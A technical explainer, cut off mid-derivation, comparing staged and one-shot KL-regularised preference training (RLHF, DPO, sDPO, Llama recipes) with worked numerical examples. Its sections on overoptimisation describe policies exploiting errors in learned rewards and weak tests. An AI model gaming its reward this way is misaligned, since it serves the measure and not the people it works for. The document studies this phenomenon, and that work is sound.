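# Iterative preference optimization: training a policy in stages compared with one-shot KL-regularised optimisation

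## What does a single round of KL-regularised preference optimisation do?

Iterative preference optimization trains a language model on judgements about which of its answers are better. Developers sample answers from the model, have people or another AI model compare them, update the model towards the preferred answers, and then repeat the cycle with the updated model. The alternative is to go through the cycle once. Both methods use the same mathematical trade-off between scoring well and staying close to the starting model, which is easiest to learn from a single round.

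Preference training comes late in the making of a language model. Developers first train a network to predict text on a very large corpus, then train it to imitate good answers to instructions. This second stage is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it produces the SFT policy. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning (RL) and here means the model viewed as a probability distribution. Given a prompt x, a policy π assigns each possible response y a probability π(y|x). SFT requires people who can write good answers. Preference training uses judgements about which of two answers is better, and it is often easier to find people who can make those. It is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although some of the methods involve no RL and much of the feedback now comes from AI models.

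### From comparisons to a reward

The training data consists of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response the annotator chose. In *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training, Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other attributes the colour to the way light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first. In the textbook procedure, the SFT policy generates both responses, which causes problems later.

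To get from choices to scores, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. If we write the strength of a response as e^r, where r can be any number, the model becomes

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

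with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the logistic function. The number r(x,y) is the reward. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, a lead of 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Only the difference matters: adding the same constant to every response to a prompt leaves all the predictions as they were. The model also rules out circular preferences, where people like the first answer better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first. Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

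Nobody observes r, so developers estimate it. They take a language model (often the SFT model itself), add a final layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. For one pair this means minimising

−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

where y_w is the response that won and y_l the one that lost. A pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 2 contributes 0.13 to the loss, and one that it ranks the wrong way round by the same margin contributes 2.13, so the mistakes do most of the work. The result is a reward model. Developers typically make only one pass over the data, because reward models easily overfit.

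### The objective and its solution

With a reward in hand, one might simply look for the policy that earns the most of it. But that policy would put all its probability on the top-scoring response to each prompt, whatever the errors in the score. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a policy maximising a reward for safety tends to avoid giving answers at all. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance:

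J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation is over prompts and over responses drawn from π. In a single round, the reference policy π_ref is the SFT policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that π_ref seldom gives. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the answers from collapsing into a few high-scoring ones.

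This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of the same course, derives line by line. Fix a prompt. The KL term is itself an average over responses from π, so the whole objective is one average:

J(π) = E[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation and lets us fold the reward into the logarithm. We now want the π that minimises

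E[log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)) )]

This would be a KL divergence between π and the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to one. So divide it by its total, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), summing over all responses. That gives a proper distribution, π*, and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π. The first is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore π* itself:

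π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

A single round multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A response that has zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero however high its reward.

Nobody can compute this rescaling exactly for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. RLHF instead approximates π* with an RL algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores each one by its reward minus β times its log ratio, and adjusts the policy slightly to make higher-scoring responses more likely. This process samples many new responses but uses no new labels. It still counts as one-shot because the reward model stays frozen throughout.

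### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses, A, B and C, and β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × e^reward | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.680 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.369 | 0.21 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 1.749, and dividing each entry by Z gives the fifth column. Expected reward rises from 0.35 to 0.81, with a KL divergence of about 0.25 nats. The objective, reward minus penalty, therefore rises from 0.35 to 0.56.

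C is now four times as likely as before, but A, the worst of the three, is still the most common answer. Moving all the probability to C would earn the full reward of 2, but the KL would be log(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, so the objective would be −1.0, which is worse than not training at all. The penalty strength β determines how far the optimum moves from the starting policy. With β = 2, the optimum leaves A at 0.56, and as β approaches zero, C takes nearly all the probability.

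### Direct preference optimization

The formula for π* also works backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

In the example, the log ratios for A, B and C are −0.56, 0.44 and 1.44, which are the original rewards minus log Z = 0.56. Anyone who had only the two policies could recover the rewards up to that constant.

Rafailov and colleagues built a training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), on this observation. The awkward term is Z(x), but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. So it cancels. Putting the remaining expression into the reward-model loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

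L_DPO(π) = −E[log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )]

Developers can minimise this loss by gradient descent on a dataset of preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. The quantity β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the policy's implicit reward. Each training step raises the probability of the winning response relative to the losing one, and the step is larger when the implicit reward is higher for the losing response. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function can be written in this form up to an added constant for each prompt, so defining the reward through the policy does not narrow the choice of rewards.

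DPO takes little compute and is easy to run, and developers still use it as a single offline stage. Lambert lists several open models from the second half of 2025 that relied on DPO, including Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, though he thinks it produces a solid model but not the best one.

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum π* in the derivation, but with limited data they can produce different policies, because the DPO loss contains only the responses in the dataset. Suppose that in the three-response example the annotators compared only A with B. The loss then depends only on the ratio of π(A) to π(B). The policy 0.40, 0.39, 0.21 fits the data perfectly, but so does 0.051, 0.049, 0.90, which gives C most of the probability without any evidence about C. In a neural network, the probability of C depends on how training on A and B affects it. An RL algorithm would sample C and penalise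 its large log ratio.

### Coverage and overoptimisation

The sampling policy in that example lacked coverage, meaning that it gave too little probability to the responses that matter for the optimum. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure coverage by the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x), where μ is the policy that produced the data and π is the policy to be learned. A small value means good coverage. In the example, the largest ratio for the optimal policy is 0.21/0.05, a little over 4, at response C. The paper proves that DPO is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy only if the data cover every possible policy, which requires a minimum probability for every possible text. For RLHF, the data need only cover the policies within a limited KL distance of the reference. The first condition is unrealistic for a language model, and the second may also be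 hard to meet, because a policy at a modest KL distance can still have a very large ratio on a rare response.

Sampling pairs from the reference policy in the example gives poor coverage of C, the best answer available. Only about 95 pairs in every 1,000 would compare C with a different response. If the reference probability of C were 0.0005, only about one pair in 1,000 would do so. A third of pairs drawn from the optimised policy would make such a comparison, but a single round doesn't include collecting those pairs. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) base their case for repeated updates mainly on this limitation, arguing that a learner confined to samples from the starting policy can never go beyond the information in its original dataset.

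RLHF with a separate reward model has a similar problem. The reward model is trained on responses that the starting policy tends to give, but optimisation moves the policy towards responses that the starting policy seldom gives, and the same reward model is used to score them. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) attributes the resulting errors to scarce feedback and a flexible network, which together produce inaccurate rewards for inputs unlike the training data. Some scores are likely to be too high and others too low, but these errors do not cancel out, because the optimiser multiplies probabilities by e^(r/β) and so favours the responses whose scores are too high.

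With a small change to the example, optimisation lowers the true expected reward. Suppose C is actually no better than A, so that the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. Suppose also that C appears in only three labelled pairs, each time against A, and wins all three, which happens by chance one time in eight. The data then set no limit on how far C's fitted reward can rise above A's, so suppose training stops with C at 4. The optimal policy for these fitted rewards gives C a probability of 0.66. The expected fitted reward rises from 0.45 to 2.82, while the expected true reward falls from 0.25 to 0.17.

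This is overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true preference stalls or falls. The term comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which treats it as a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The paper used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges because human labels are expensive. Overoptimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, which shows up as poor accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind as the training pairs. A reward model can be accurate on such pairs and still score the optimised policy's responses wrongly.

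A larger β keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable but reduces the gain. How far the policy should move from the reference policy depends on the number of labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the KL budget in nats and M is the number of comparisons. In this model, the useful budget grows only with the logarithm of M, so a thousand times as many comparisons justify about 7 more nats. The model is crude because it treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so a label on two responses gives no information about any third. It also assumes that developers choose all the pairs before they know anything about the rewards. This assumption fits one-shot training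 reasonably well, but not a procedure that samples its later pairs from a policy already trained on the earlier ones.

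## What is a stage, and what changes from one to the next?

In its full form, a stage is one cycle of sampling, labelling and policy update, but many methods called "iterative" leave out part of the cycle. Developers can change six things between one policy optimisation and the next: the sampling policy, the prompts, the preference labels, the reward model, the reference policy and the weights from which training starts. For example, a second stage can sample from the policy that the first stage produced, and so gather more evidence about good answers that the starting policy seldom gave, such as C in the three-response example.

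The reference policy and the starting weights are easy to confuse because they are the same model in a single round. Changing the reference policy changes the target of training, because the reference appears in the formula for the optimum. The starting weights do not appear in that formula, so a perfect optimiser would reach the same policy from any of them. They affect the result only because real training stops before it reaches the optimum.

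"Stage" has a second meaning in this literature. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment, calls ordinary RLHF "two-stage" because reward modelling comes first and policy optimisation second. Both steps fit inside one stage of iterative training.

### Iterated RLHF with new human labels

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open-weight chat models, describes a procedure in which nearly everything changes from one stage to the next. Annotators wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model, chose one, and rated the strength of their preference on a four-point scale. They worked in 14 weekly batches, with 5,561 comparisons in the first, 249,356 in the last, and about 1.4 million in total. As the labels arrived, Meta retrained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and used them to train a new version of the policy.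 The new version then supplied answers for annotators to compare.

Meta trained five such versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, roughly one for every three batches of labels. The early ones used rejection sampling, in which the latest model produced several answers to each prompt, the best available reward model picked one, and the policy learned to imitate it. Later, Meta added PPO on top, with a KL penalty for distance from the original policy. Each new version started again from the base model, so the previous version's weights were used only to generate data for the next one.

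Meta collected new labels because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" when the policy starts giving answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Meta also had the previous version of the policy answer some of the prompts in the next round of annotation, which let it compare the old and new versions at no extra cost.

Meta also asked annotators to begin with simple prompts and move to harder ones. As both answers in a comparison improved, annotators more often rated the winner only negligibly better or said they were unsure, so a label from a late batch probably carried less information than one from an early batch.

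Renewing the data can mean adding to it or replacing it. Up to RLHF-V3, Meta trained each version only on answers from the version before, and V3 was worse than its predecessors at some things, such as writing rhymes. Meta then trained later versions on the best answers from all earlier ones as well. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, for its next generation, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but trained the policy, through DPO, mainly on the latest batches, because these came from models close to the one in training.

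Llama 3 went through six rounds. In each, Meta collected new human comparisons and trained a reward model, which it used to select the best of 10 to 30 sampled answers per prompt. Meta then fine-tuned a pretrained checkpoint on those answers and other data, and finished with DPO at β = 0.1. Some annotators also edited the winning answer, which gave a ranking of three answers. Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially on following instructions.

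Neither report shows how much the staging itself contributed. With GPT-4 as the judge, the last Llama 2 version won more than 60% of its comparisons with ChatGPT, and earlier versions won a smaller share. But each version was also trained on more labels than the one before, and the training algorithm changed partway through.

### Iterative DPO

Few groups can pay for a million human comparisons. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published a procedure that others could reproduce with open data, and it became a common template for iterative DPO. They trained a reward model once, on a mixture of public preference datasets, and used it in place of human annotators. Their policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model that they had fine-tuned themselves. Each of the three stages went as follows.

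1. Take the current policy (in the first stage, the SFT policy) and 20,000 new prompts. Generate 16 responses to each, some at a higher sampling temperature than others, so that they vary.
2. Score the responses with the reward model. The best and the worst become a preference pair, unless they are identical.
3. Add the new pairs to those from earlier stages.
4. Run DPO on the accumulated pairs with β = 0.1, starting from the current policy but keeping the SFT policy as the reference.

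At the end, a validation set decides which of the policies to keep.

In the theoretical version of the algorithm, one policy makes the best use of the data so far while a second looks for responses whose quality is still uncertain. Nobody can compute that uncertainty for a real language model, so Dong and colleagues instead paired the best and worst responses to make the two differ as much as possible. In step 4, they also trained from the latest policy, whereas Xiong and colleagues had gone back to the SFT weights at every stage, as Anthropic had in its 2022 experiments. Continuing from the latest policy halved the training time, and the results were no worse.

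| Policy | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.2 | 5.6 | 7.69 | 74.2 | 53.4 |
| One-shot DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | 8.17 | 79.8 | 61.8 |
| Iterative DPO, three stages | 31.3 | 29.1 | 8.46 | 80.7 | 60.4 |

The first three columns are chat benchmarks judged by a stronger model, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Staging helped most on the chat benchmarks and made little difference to the other two. The one-shot and iterative policies learned from different pairs, so the gap between them reflects both staging and the difference in data. Dong and colleagues could also push the AlpacaEval score to 44.8, but performance on the academic benchmarks then fell significantly, and they chose not to present that model as their result.

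In iterative DPO with a frozen reward model, each stage adds new labels but no new human judgements. Everything the policy could learn about what people prefer was already in the reward model before the first stage, as in one-shot RLHF with PPO. The stages give DPO fresh responses to learn from, but they cannot correct the reward model's errors.

### From offline to online

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how often the sampling policy changes with a single number, s. One copy of the policy trains while another generates responses, and the trained weights are copied into the generator after every s updates. Training is online when s = 1, offline if the weights are never copied, and periodic in between. Dong and colleagues' procedure is towards the offline end, with about 310 updates between changes of the sampling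 policy, because it goes through 20,000 pairs twice in batches of 128.

The experiments at Meta started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On Math500, a set of mathematics problems with checkable answers, the starting model solved 47.4% and offline DPO raised this to 53.7%. Periodic DPO with s = 100 reached 58.9% and online DPO 58.7%, a difference well within the error. On open-ended instructions, where a frozen reward model chose the pairs, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 27.3% to 53.2% with offline DPO, 81.6% with s = 10 and 83.1% with online DPO. Periodic refreshes therefore gave nearly all the benefit of refreshing the samples at every step. This is convenient because the generator can produce responses in parallel between copies without waiting for the trainer.

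A program or a reward model produced each of these labels in a fraction of a second. Human annotators cannot keep up with s = 10, or even s = 100. Meta's weekly batches for Llama 2 are closer to a pace people can manage. A run that uses new human labels therefore almost has to be periodic, unless a reward model supplies labels between batches.

### Stages that need no new labels

Some methods renew neither the responses nor the labels. In *sDPO* (stepwise DPO), Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) divided an existing preference dataset into parts and ran DPO on one part after another. The policy from each step became both the starting point and the reference for the next. They argued that DPO trains a policy to separate winning from losing responses more clearly than the reference does, so with a better reference, the policy is trained to separate them more clearly still.

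The sDPO experiments trained SOLAR, a 10.7-billion-parameter model, on about 12,000 preference pairs from one source and then about 60,000 from another. The sources were ordered from easy to hard, where a source is easy if the initial model already ranks most of its pairs correctly. On an average of four multiple-choice benchmarks, the SFT model scored 69.5, DPO on all the data at once scored 72.7, and sDPO scored 74.3. More than two-thirds of sDPO's gain over DPO came from TruthfulQA alone.

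In a further run, the researchers split the same data at random and still moved the reference between steps. The score was 72.6, no better than ordinary DPO. Moving the reference therefore had no measurable effect by itself, and the improvement depended on which data came first. It is less clear whether difficulty was the reason, since the easy and hard parts also came from different datasets.

The parts of the preference data used in different stages should not overlap. After the second step, the policy favoured the winning responses in its own training data so strongly that the researchers took this as a sign of overfitting and warned against using such a model as a reference on the same pairs. Using an open model as a reference carries this risk, because its training data may be unknown.

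Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, separated ordering from the moving reference more cleanly. Their method, SCPO, aims to stop models that describe images from mentioning things that are not there. It sorts preference pairs by a difficulty score and trains on 5,000 easy pairs, then 9,000 medium, then 7,000 hard. The score is the sum of three standardised measures: how uncertain the model is, how similar the two images in a pair are in meaning, and how much they differ in visual structure. After each set, the current policy becomes the new reference, which resets the KL penalty to zero.

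With neither sorting nor a moving reference, 9.0% of the model's descriptions on one benchmark contained an invented object. The rate was still 9.0% with the moving reference alone, 9.7% with sorting alone, and 7.0% with both. When Li and colleagues reversed the order, from hard to easy, it rose to 12.3%. The moving reference helped here only when combined with sorting, which agrees with sDPO. But the benchmark has only 300 items, so the best version and the version with neither differ by about six descriptions. On a second benchmark of 96 images, each component helped a little alone, and both together helped more.

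A new stage can also keep the same data and change the criteria for judging responses. In *STAGE*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 15 criteria, including accuracy, creativity and candour, and introduced them one at a time. A fixed language model scored every response on each criterion, and PPO optimised a weighted average of the scores for all the criteria introduced so far, with more weight on those where the response scored low.

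The method includes an explicit test for when to move on. For each active criterion, let m_t be the average score in batch t and M_t the highest average so far in the current stage. A new criterion enters when, for all active criteria,

M_t − m_t < ε  and  the sum of (M − m) over the last W batches < ε_c

or when the stage has used up its allowance of steps, 100 in the main experiment. The first condition rules out a bad latest batch and the second a bad recent run. Neither requires that the policy has stopped improving: if a score rises in every batch, the gap is always zero. Read literally, the test even passes on the first batch of a stage, so in practice it needs a minimum wait that the formulas do not contain. The researchers describe it as a test of local stability and make no claim that it measures mastery.

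On an average of 16 benchmarks, a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 32.8 before training, 39.3 after PPO on all 15 criteria at once, and 44.8 with STAGE. An 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar gain. For the smaller model, however, STAGE's advantage over ordinary PPO comes entirely from two benchmarks of needless refusal, and on the other 14 it did slightly worse on average. A version without the chosen order or the test for starting a new stage already had most of the improvement on those two. The results come from single runs, and Tong and colleagues did not count how often the test, rather than the step limit, triggered a new stage.

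These curricula also give no general rule for ordering stages. STAGE introduces the hardest criteria first, whereas sDPO and SCPO begin with the easiest data. These findings do not strictly conflict, because the difficulty of a criterion differs from the difficulty of a pair.

The table compares the methods by what they renew at a stage boundary. STAGE has no row because it changes the list of criteria in the reward.

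| Method | Prompts | Sampling policy | Labels | Reward model | Reference policy | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | New, harder | Latest versions | New, human | Retrained | Original policy | Base model |
| Llama 3 | New, harder | Latest models | New, human | Retrained on all data | That round's SFT policy (implied) | Pretrained model |
| Iterative DPO (Dong and colleagues) | New | Latest policy | New, from reward model | Unchanged | SFT policy | Previous policy |
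| Periodic DPO (Lanchantin and colleagues) | Same pool | Policy from the last copy | New, from reward model or answer checker | Unchanged | Fixed or moving | Current policy |
| sDPO | Next part of dataset | None | Existing | None | Previous policy | Previous policy |
| SCPO | Next, harder part | None | Existing | None | Previous policy | Previous policy |

Only the two Llama procedures add new information about human preferences after training begins. The entries in the reference column differ just as much, and other methods fall between its extremes. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), for instance, runs three rounds of DPO with a weighted merge of the current and earlier policies as the reference.

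### Preference stages in 2025 and 2026

Since the Llama reports, developers have come to rely heavily on RL with checkable rewards, where a program decides whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code works. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why one team used it instead of RLHF to train the language model Mellum 2. Every training prompt had an unambiguous check, so the team needed no reward model, "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". They ran RL on two separate SFT models, with neither run building on the other, to produce one version that answers directly and another that reasons first.

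Checkable rewards remove Meta's main reason for collecting labels in rounds. A program that compares answers does not become less accurate when the policy's outputs change, although the policy may still learn to exploit a weak test. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL after pretraining, reports that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work. The guide describes preference tuning as good for shaping taste but poor for shaping correctness.

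Recent open recipes that still use preferences tend to do so in a single stage. The late-2025 models that Lambert lists ran DPO once, offline. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, has an RLHF stage that samples responses online but uses no new human annotation. It takes prompts from an old public preference dataset, ignores the dataset's labels, and scores the policy's fresh responses with an open reward model.

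A single run can also use both kinds of reward. Lanchantin and colleagues mixed mathematics problems and open-ended instructions in the same batches, scoring the first with a checker and the second with a reward model. Training on the mixture gave better average results across both than training on either alone, and it also improved performance on the open-ended instructions.

Companies may train in more stages than their published recipes show. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production RLHF is "rarely a single pass", since developers keep updating the preference data, reward models, safety policies and evaluation prompts. This fits the Llama reports, but the textbook describes the industry in general and gives no number of rounds to compare with Meta's five and six.

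## If the reward stayed the same, would several stages give a different policy from one?

With exact optimisation, extra stages change nothing if the KL penalty is always measured from the SFT policy. If the penalty is instead measured from the policy produced by the previous stage, each stage moves the policy further from the SFT policy, even without new information about the reward. An apparent benefit of fresh data in staged training can therefore come from a weaker overall KL penalty than in one-shot training.

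If the reference, reward and β all stay the same, a second stage has the same optimum as the first, so it can't improve a policy that has already reached that optimum. All three stages of Dong and colleagues' iterative DPO had the same optimum for this reason, so the later stages could help only by bringing the policy closer to it.

### Moving the reference

Suppose now that each policy becomes the reference for the next stage, with the same reward and the same β. Write π_0 for the SFT policy, and ∝ for "proportional to", which lets us leave out the constants that make the probabilities sum to one. Then

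π_1 ∝ π_0 · exp(r/β)

π_2 ∝ π_1 · exp(r/β) ∝ π_0 · exp(2r/β)

and after K stages

π_K ∝ π_0 · exp(K·r/β)

If the reward stays the same and each stage is regularised towards the previous stage's policy, K stages at strength β have the same optimum as one stage at strength β/K. For example, four stages at β = 0.1 have the same target as one stage at β = 0.025. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove this by induction in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*. They study RL with checkable rewards, but the argument works for any bounded reward.

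In the three-response example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, further stages give these policies:

| Stages completed | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from previous policy | KL from SFT policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 1.75 | 0.16 | 2.00 |

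A single stage at β = 0.5 produces the same policy as the two stages, shown in the third row. Whether that policy is an improvement depends on how heavily distance from the SFT policy should be penalized. The original objective subtracts 1 for each nat of that distance. Under it, the two-stage policy scores 1.38 − 1.11, which is 0.28 when computed from unrounded values, compared with 0.56 for the one-stage policy at β = 1 and 0.35 for the untrained policy.

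With enough stages, C takes nearly all the probability. The KL penalty was meant to prevent this collapse onto the top-scoring answer. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) bounds how quickly it happens. After K exact stages, the expected reward is within β·log(C_base)/K of the highest possible, where C_base is the average of 1/p over prompts and p is the SFT policy's probability of giving a best response. Here C_base is 20, so the bound after three stages is 1.0, and the actual shortfall is 0.25.

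If a staged run uses K stages, a moving reference and the same β as a one-shot run, its KL penalty is therefore effectively K times weaker. A fair comparison also needs a one-shot run at β/K.

### Why the KL readings do not add up

The two stages in the table report KLs of 0.25 and 0.28 nats, which sum to 0.53, yet the policy ends 1.11 nats from where it began. The gap arises because each KL is an average over the responses of a different policy. The first reading averages log(π_1/π_0) over responses from π_1. The distance from the start needs that same log ratio averaged over responses from π_2, which gives more of exactly those responses that the first stage made more likely. Since the log ratio is r/β minus a constant, the two averages differ by the second stage's gain in reward, divided by β:

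KL(π_2 ‖ π_0) = KL(π_2 ‖ π_1) + KL(π_1 ‖ π_0) + (E_π₂[r] − E_π₁[r])/β

In the example, this is 0.280 + 0.252 + 0.574 = 1.106. This sum is a case of the KL three-point identity, which *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses in a convergence proof for RL. The last term is positive whenever the second stage pushes in the same direction as the first. If the second stage partly reversed the first, the term would be negative, and the policy could end up closer to the SFT policy than the separate KL readings would indicate.

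The third stage's own KL is only 0.16 nats, the smallest so far, while the distance from the start almost doubles. A developer who watches only the KL within each stage would think that the policy was settling down. Li and colleagues moved the reference in SCPO partly because the KL from a fixed reference can become arbitrarily large when a preferred response has almost no probability under it. Moving the reference keeps the measured KL moderate but does not bring the policy nearer to the SFT policy, so a developer has to measure that distance separately.

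### When the reward changes between stages

The derivation does not need the reward to stay the same. If stage k uses reward r_k, each stage contributes its own factor, and

π_K ∝ π_0 · exp((r_1 + r_2 + … + r_K)/β)

With a moving reference, the policy keeps everything it learned in earlier stages, including the mistakes, whereas the latest reward is the only one that affects the policy when the reference is fixed.

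An earlier variant of the example shows the difference. The true rewards were 0, 1 and 0, but three lucky comparisons gave C a fitted reward of 4. Suppose new labels either correct this error completely before the second stage or do not correct it at all.

| Fitted reward of C, stages 1 and 2 | Reference | Final probability of C | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, then 0 | Fixed | 0.03 | 0.48 |
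| 4, then 0 | Moving | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 4, then 4 | Fixed | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 4, then 4 | Moving | 0.98 | 0.01 |

In the second row, the final reward is accurate, but the policy still gives C more than half the time. A correct reward of 0 adds no further error, but it doesn't remove the first stage's error. To cancel that error, the second stage would have to give C a reward of −4, which is equally wrong in the opposite direction. In the last row, both stages make the same error, so its contribution to the exponent doubles, just as it would in a single stage at β/2. *TPMM-DPO* describes the same effect in iterative DPO, where noisy labels distort one stage's policy and the next stage uses that policy as its reference.

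Reward errors that differ from stage to stage can partly cancel. The sum of K rewards is K times their average, so the final policy is also the one-shot optimum for the average reward at strength β/K. If the errors are independent, the true reward's contribution to the exponent grows with K, while the errors' contribution grows only with √K. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) explains this advantage for ordinary RL, where a KL penalty against the previous policy makes each new policy depend on the average of all past value estimates. But *StaQ* (2025) questions whether the errors are independent enough to cancel in practice, because developers usually reuse the same network from one iteration to the next and train it on overlapping data. Preference training has the same problem, since a frozen reward model repeats its errors exactly, and a reward model that Meta retrained on all its past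 comparisons would have repeated many of them.

The order of the stages also doesn't change the sum of their rewards. If every stage could fit its reward exactly, sDPO and SCPO would each reach the same policy whether training went from easy to hard or from hard to easy. The ordering effects in those experiments must therefore come from the ways real training departs from the formula, such as limited data and incomplete optimisation.

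Some methods lie between a fixed and a moving reference. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, penalise distance from both the previous policy π_t and a fixed reference μ. Each update has the form

π_{t+1} ∝ μ^(αη) · π_t^(1−αη) · exp(η·Q)

where η is the step size, α is the strength of the pull towards μ, and Q scores a response by how often it leads to a preferred conversation. Put a constant reward r in place of Q, start from μ, and take α = 1 and η = 1/2. Each step then halves the exponent that the policy has built up and adds r/2, so the exponent goes through r/2, 3r/4 and 7r/8 on its way to r. The policy converges to the one-shot optimum at β = α instead of moving away for ever, and the effect of a mistaken reward halves at every later step.

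### DPO fits the whole reward again

When the reference is fixed, a second stage of DPO learns only what the first missed. In the example, the rewards of B and A differ by 1, and after one exact stage the policy's implicit rewards do too. If the second stage draws new labels for the same comparison, they agree with what the policy already encodes, so on average training on them doesn't change it.

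Moving the reference erases that record. The implicit reward is β·log(π/π_ref), and at the start of the second stage π and π_ref are the same model, so every response has an implicit reward of zero. As far as the DPO loss is concerned, the policy knows nothing about B and A. Training continues until the implicit rewards differ by 1 again, this time relative to the new reference:

| | Odds of B against A | Implicit reward difference, fixed reference | Implicit reward difference, moving reference |
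|---|---|---|---|
| SFT policy | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Start of stage 2 | 0.97 | 1 | 0 |
| End of stage 2, fixed reference | 0.97 | 1 | – |
| End of stage 2, moving reference | 2.64 | – | 1 |

People's preferences have not changed, but the policy is now 2.6 times as likely to give B as A. This is relevant to sDPO's warning against using the same pairs in two steps, because a pair used in both shifts the policy twice.

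Li and colleagues see the reset as an advantage. If the winning response has a tiny probability under a fixed reference, the implicit reward difference becomes very large as the policy learns to give that response. The gradient of the loss then vanishes, and training on that pair stalls. A moving reference keeps the difference in a moderate range. That helps when the policy has stalled too early, but DPO also relies on the shrinking gradient to converge, and resetting the reference makes the policy start changing again whether or not it needed more training.

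### The mirror-descent reading

Training with a moving reference is a form of mirror descent, a standard optimisation method that generalises gradient descent. Each step balances improvement in the objective against distance from the current point, using a chosen measure of distance. *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) gives the version for policies, in which one term favours actions with high estimated value and the other keeps the new policy close to the current one. With KL as the distance, each step multiplies the current probabilities by exp(r/β), as in the stage derived above. The strength β acts as an inverse step size.

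This connection brings with it a standard guarantee, called a regret bound. Choose any fixed policy π† for comparison, and add up how much less reward than π† each stage's sampling policy earns. The bound comes from following the distance between π† and the current policy. An exact stage changes it as follows:

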